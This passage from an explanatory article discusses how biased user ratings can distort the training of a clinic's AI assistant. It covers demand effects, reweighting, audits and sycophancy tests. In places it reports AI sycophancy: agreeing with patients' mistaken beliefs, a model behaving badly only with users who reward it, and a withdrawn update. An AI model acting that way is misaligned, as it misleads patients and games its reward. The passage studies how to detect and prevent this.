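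The clinic could apply the method to ratings. Suppose the new version averages 5.3 out of seven among patients who read that the team expects high ratings and 5.0 among those who read that it expects low ones, while the old version averages 4.8 and 4.6. Without any demand, the new version's lead should be between 0.2 (5.0 − 4.8) and 0.7 (5.3 − 4.6), so it is ahead even in the worst case. If the old version had averaged 5.1 and 4.9, the lead could have been anything from −0.1 to 0.4, and the clinic couldn't have said which version patients preferred.

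Assigning patients to versions at random would not have been enough, because the version itself can hint at what the team wants. De Quidt and colleagues give the example of a player who would share $4 of $10 whether or not the recipient knows that the player is choosing. If the player supposes that the researchers want generosity when the recipient knows and selfishness when the recipient doesn't, he gives $5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The measured effect of the recipient's knowledge is then $5, although the real effect is zero. Similarly, patients might guess from a cheerful new opening which version the team is proud of.

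One of the method's two assumptions is that people don't do the opposite of what the researchers ask. In an online appendix, de Quidt and colleagues report on people who made choices both with and without such a request. When the researchers asked for larger amounts, 180 of 266 people in the money-sharing game chose a larger amount and seven chose a smaller one. In the investment task, 146 of 247 complied and 16 did the opposite. A few such people have little effect on the averages.

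The other assumption, that the push is at least as strong as the cues already there, is harder to check. The weak sentence probably meets this condition in an online experiment, where participants never meet a researcher. It might not when participants are in a small room with the developer who has just introduced "my new player". A team in that position should use the strong wording and accept a wide range, or better, ask the developer to leave the room.

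The drawback is that the clinic deliberately distorts some patients' ratings. The clinic can use those ratings to judge how much to trust the others, but they don't belong in the training set.

### Correcting the data

Logs of everyday use need other methods, since no moderator or random assignment decides who rates an answer. Statisticians often correct for uneven response by weighting each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of responding. Suppose the clinic has 500 regular patients and 500 new ones. One regular in ten leaves a rating, which gives 50 ratings, 10 of them negative. Only one new patient in 50 does, which gives 10 ratings, six of them negative. In the raw data, 16 of 60 ratings are negative, or 27%. With weights, each regular who rates stands for 10 patients and each new patient who rates stands for 50:

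(10 × 10 + 6 × 50) / 1,000 = 40%

The 40% is right only if, within each group, the patients who leave ratings resemble those who don't. If unhappy new patients are the most likely to leave a rating, the true figure is lower, and we can't tell from the log by how much. This problem is usual with feedback because satisfaction affects who responds. Large weights also make the estimate sensitive to individual ratings. One accidental click by a new patient moves the clinic's estimate by five percentage points. And if a group never leaves ratings, such as patients who can't read the buttons, weighting can't make up for the missing data.

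Asking a random sample of patients is better. The clinic could phone 100 of them, regardless of whether or what they clicked, and ask what the assistant told them and whether it was right. If most of them answer, the clinic learns roughly how satisfied the silent patients are and can recalculate its weights. Politeness biases answers given by phone, so the questions should again be about what happened.

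The clinic can check any label that involves a factual claim against a source, whatever caused the error. This includes approvals as well as corrections and edits. A nurse could compare 200 randomly chosen approved answers about fasting with the instructions, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes an answer. If 30 are wrong, about 15% of the approvals on this subject reward an error, and the clinic can remove the ones it found and decide whether to trust the rest. The check doesn't show whether patients approved wrong answers out of politeness or by mistake, but that hardly matters for finding these errors.

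Xu and colleagues gained little accuracy by filtering out BlenderBot's hostile users, so such users are a smaller problem than they seem. Judging users on questions with known answers would be safer than judging them on how often they contradict a model's predictions. Someone who repeatedly approves of wrong fasting times and rejects right ones is either hostile or badly misinformed, and the clinic can ignore her ratings of fasting advice either way. But the clinic should thank a user who keeps rejecting an answer that a nurse then finds to be wrong.

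### Limits and tests before release

Any remaining bias will affect the reward, so a developer should also limit the ratings' weight. In the earlier invented example, the main signal subtracts 0.5 for flattery and the ratings add 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total, flattery raises the total reward when 0.9w is greater than 0.5(1 − w), or when w is above about 36%. Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a real model, but a developer can train several copies with different shares and test how each behaves. But a low limit also weakens any honest information in the ratings.

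The tests must not depend on users' approval, a mistake OpenAI made in its trial of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. To test for sycophancy, the clinic can ask the assistant 100 questions in two forms, one neutral ("May I have breakfast before this test?") and one that includes a mistaken belief ("I can have breakfast first, can't I?"). If adding the mistaken belief changes a right answer to a wrong one in 4 cases with the old version and 19 with the new one, the new version has learned to agree, however much patients like it. The test should also include patients whose beliefs are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone would pass.

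A general test can still miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues found, which behaved well with nearly everyone but badly with the 2% of users who rewarded bad behavior. The test should therefore include some questions from patients who say they are frightened or desperate for good news. The clinic will have to invent most of these questions, and it may not think of the right ones.

### When people know they are training a model

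The simplest way to get unaffected ratings would be to train on patients who don't know their words will train a model, but that isn't acceptable, because they might have refused. Hiding the developer's version from a patient is different, because she can learn that detail an hour later without harm. Any honest method has to start with patients who have been told the facts and have agreed, as Szymanski and colleagues imply when they advise naming each use in the consent form.

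The clinic could randomise a reminder that ratings may train the assistant. All patients read this at the start, but only a random half see it again beside the rating buttons. Suppose 30% of patients with the reminder press thumbs-down on a correct but wordy answer, compared with 22% of those without it. The reminder has then raised the thumbs-down rate by eight percentage points. This test costs almost nothing and can run in everyday use. But it measures only the effect of being reminded about training while rating. Patients without the reminder also know about the training, so the full effect of knowing could be larger. The reminder may also lead patients to think the team wants a particular kind of rating.

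For a cleaner comparison, the clinic can tell a randomly chosen half of its participants that it will record their answers and use them only to evaluate the assistant, and then keep that promise. Both groups know they are being studied, so the difference between them comes from knowing that their answers will train the assistant. The clinic loses half of its training labels, which matters when it has only 120. It also has to use different people for the two conditions, because patients who start by training the assistant may keep answering as if they still were. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had stopped.

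The clinic can also ask for the score and the lesson separately, with "Did this help you?" and "What should the assistant learn from this?" The extra question will discourage some people from answering, and the answer to one question may influence the answer to the other, so the clinic should vary which comes first. Even then, a patient who knows about the training might adjust her score to teach the assistant something.

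The closest evidence for these methods comes from studies of bargaining games by Treiman and colleagues and of a music player by Cen and colleagues. Neither group tested the pair of questions, or a reminder for people who had already agreed to training, with an AI assistant.

The last two methods would work well together. If patients whose sessions stay out of training give the same pair of answers as patients whose sessions are used, then patients are judging differently for other people than for themselves, and knowing about the training has little effect on their answers. If only the answers to "Did this help you?" shift among patients whose sessions are used, the clinic has found a bias in the score and can estimate its size.
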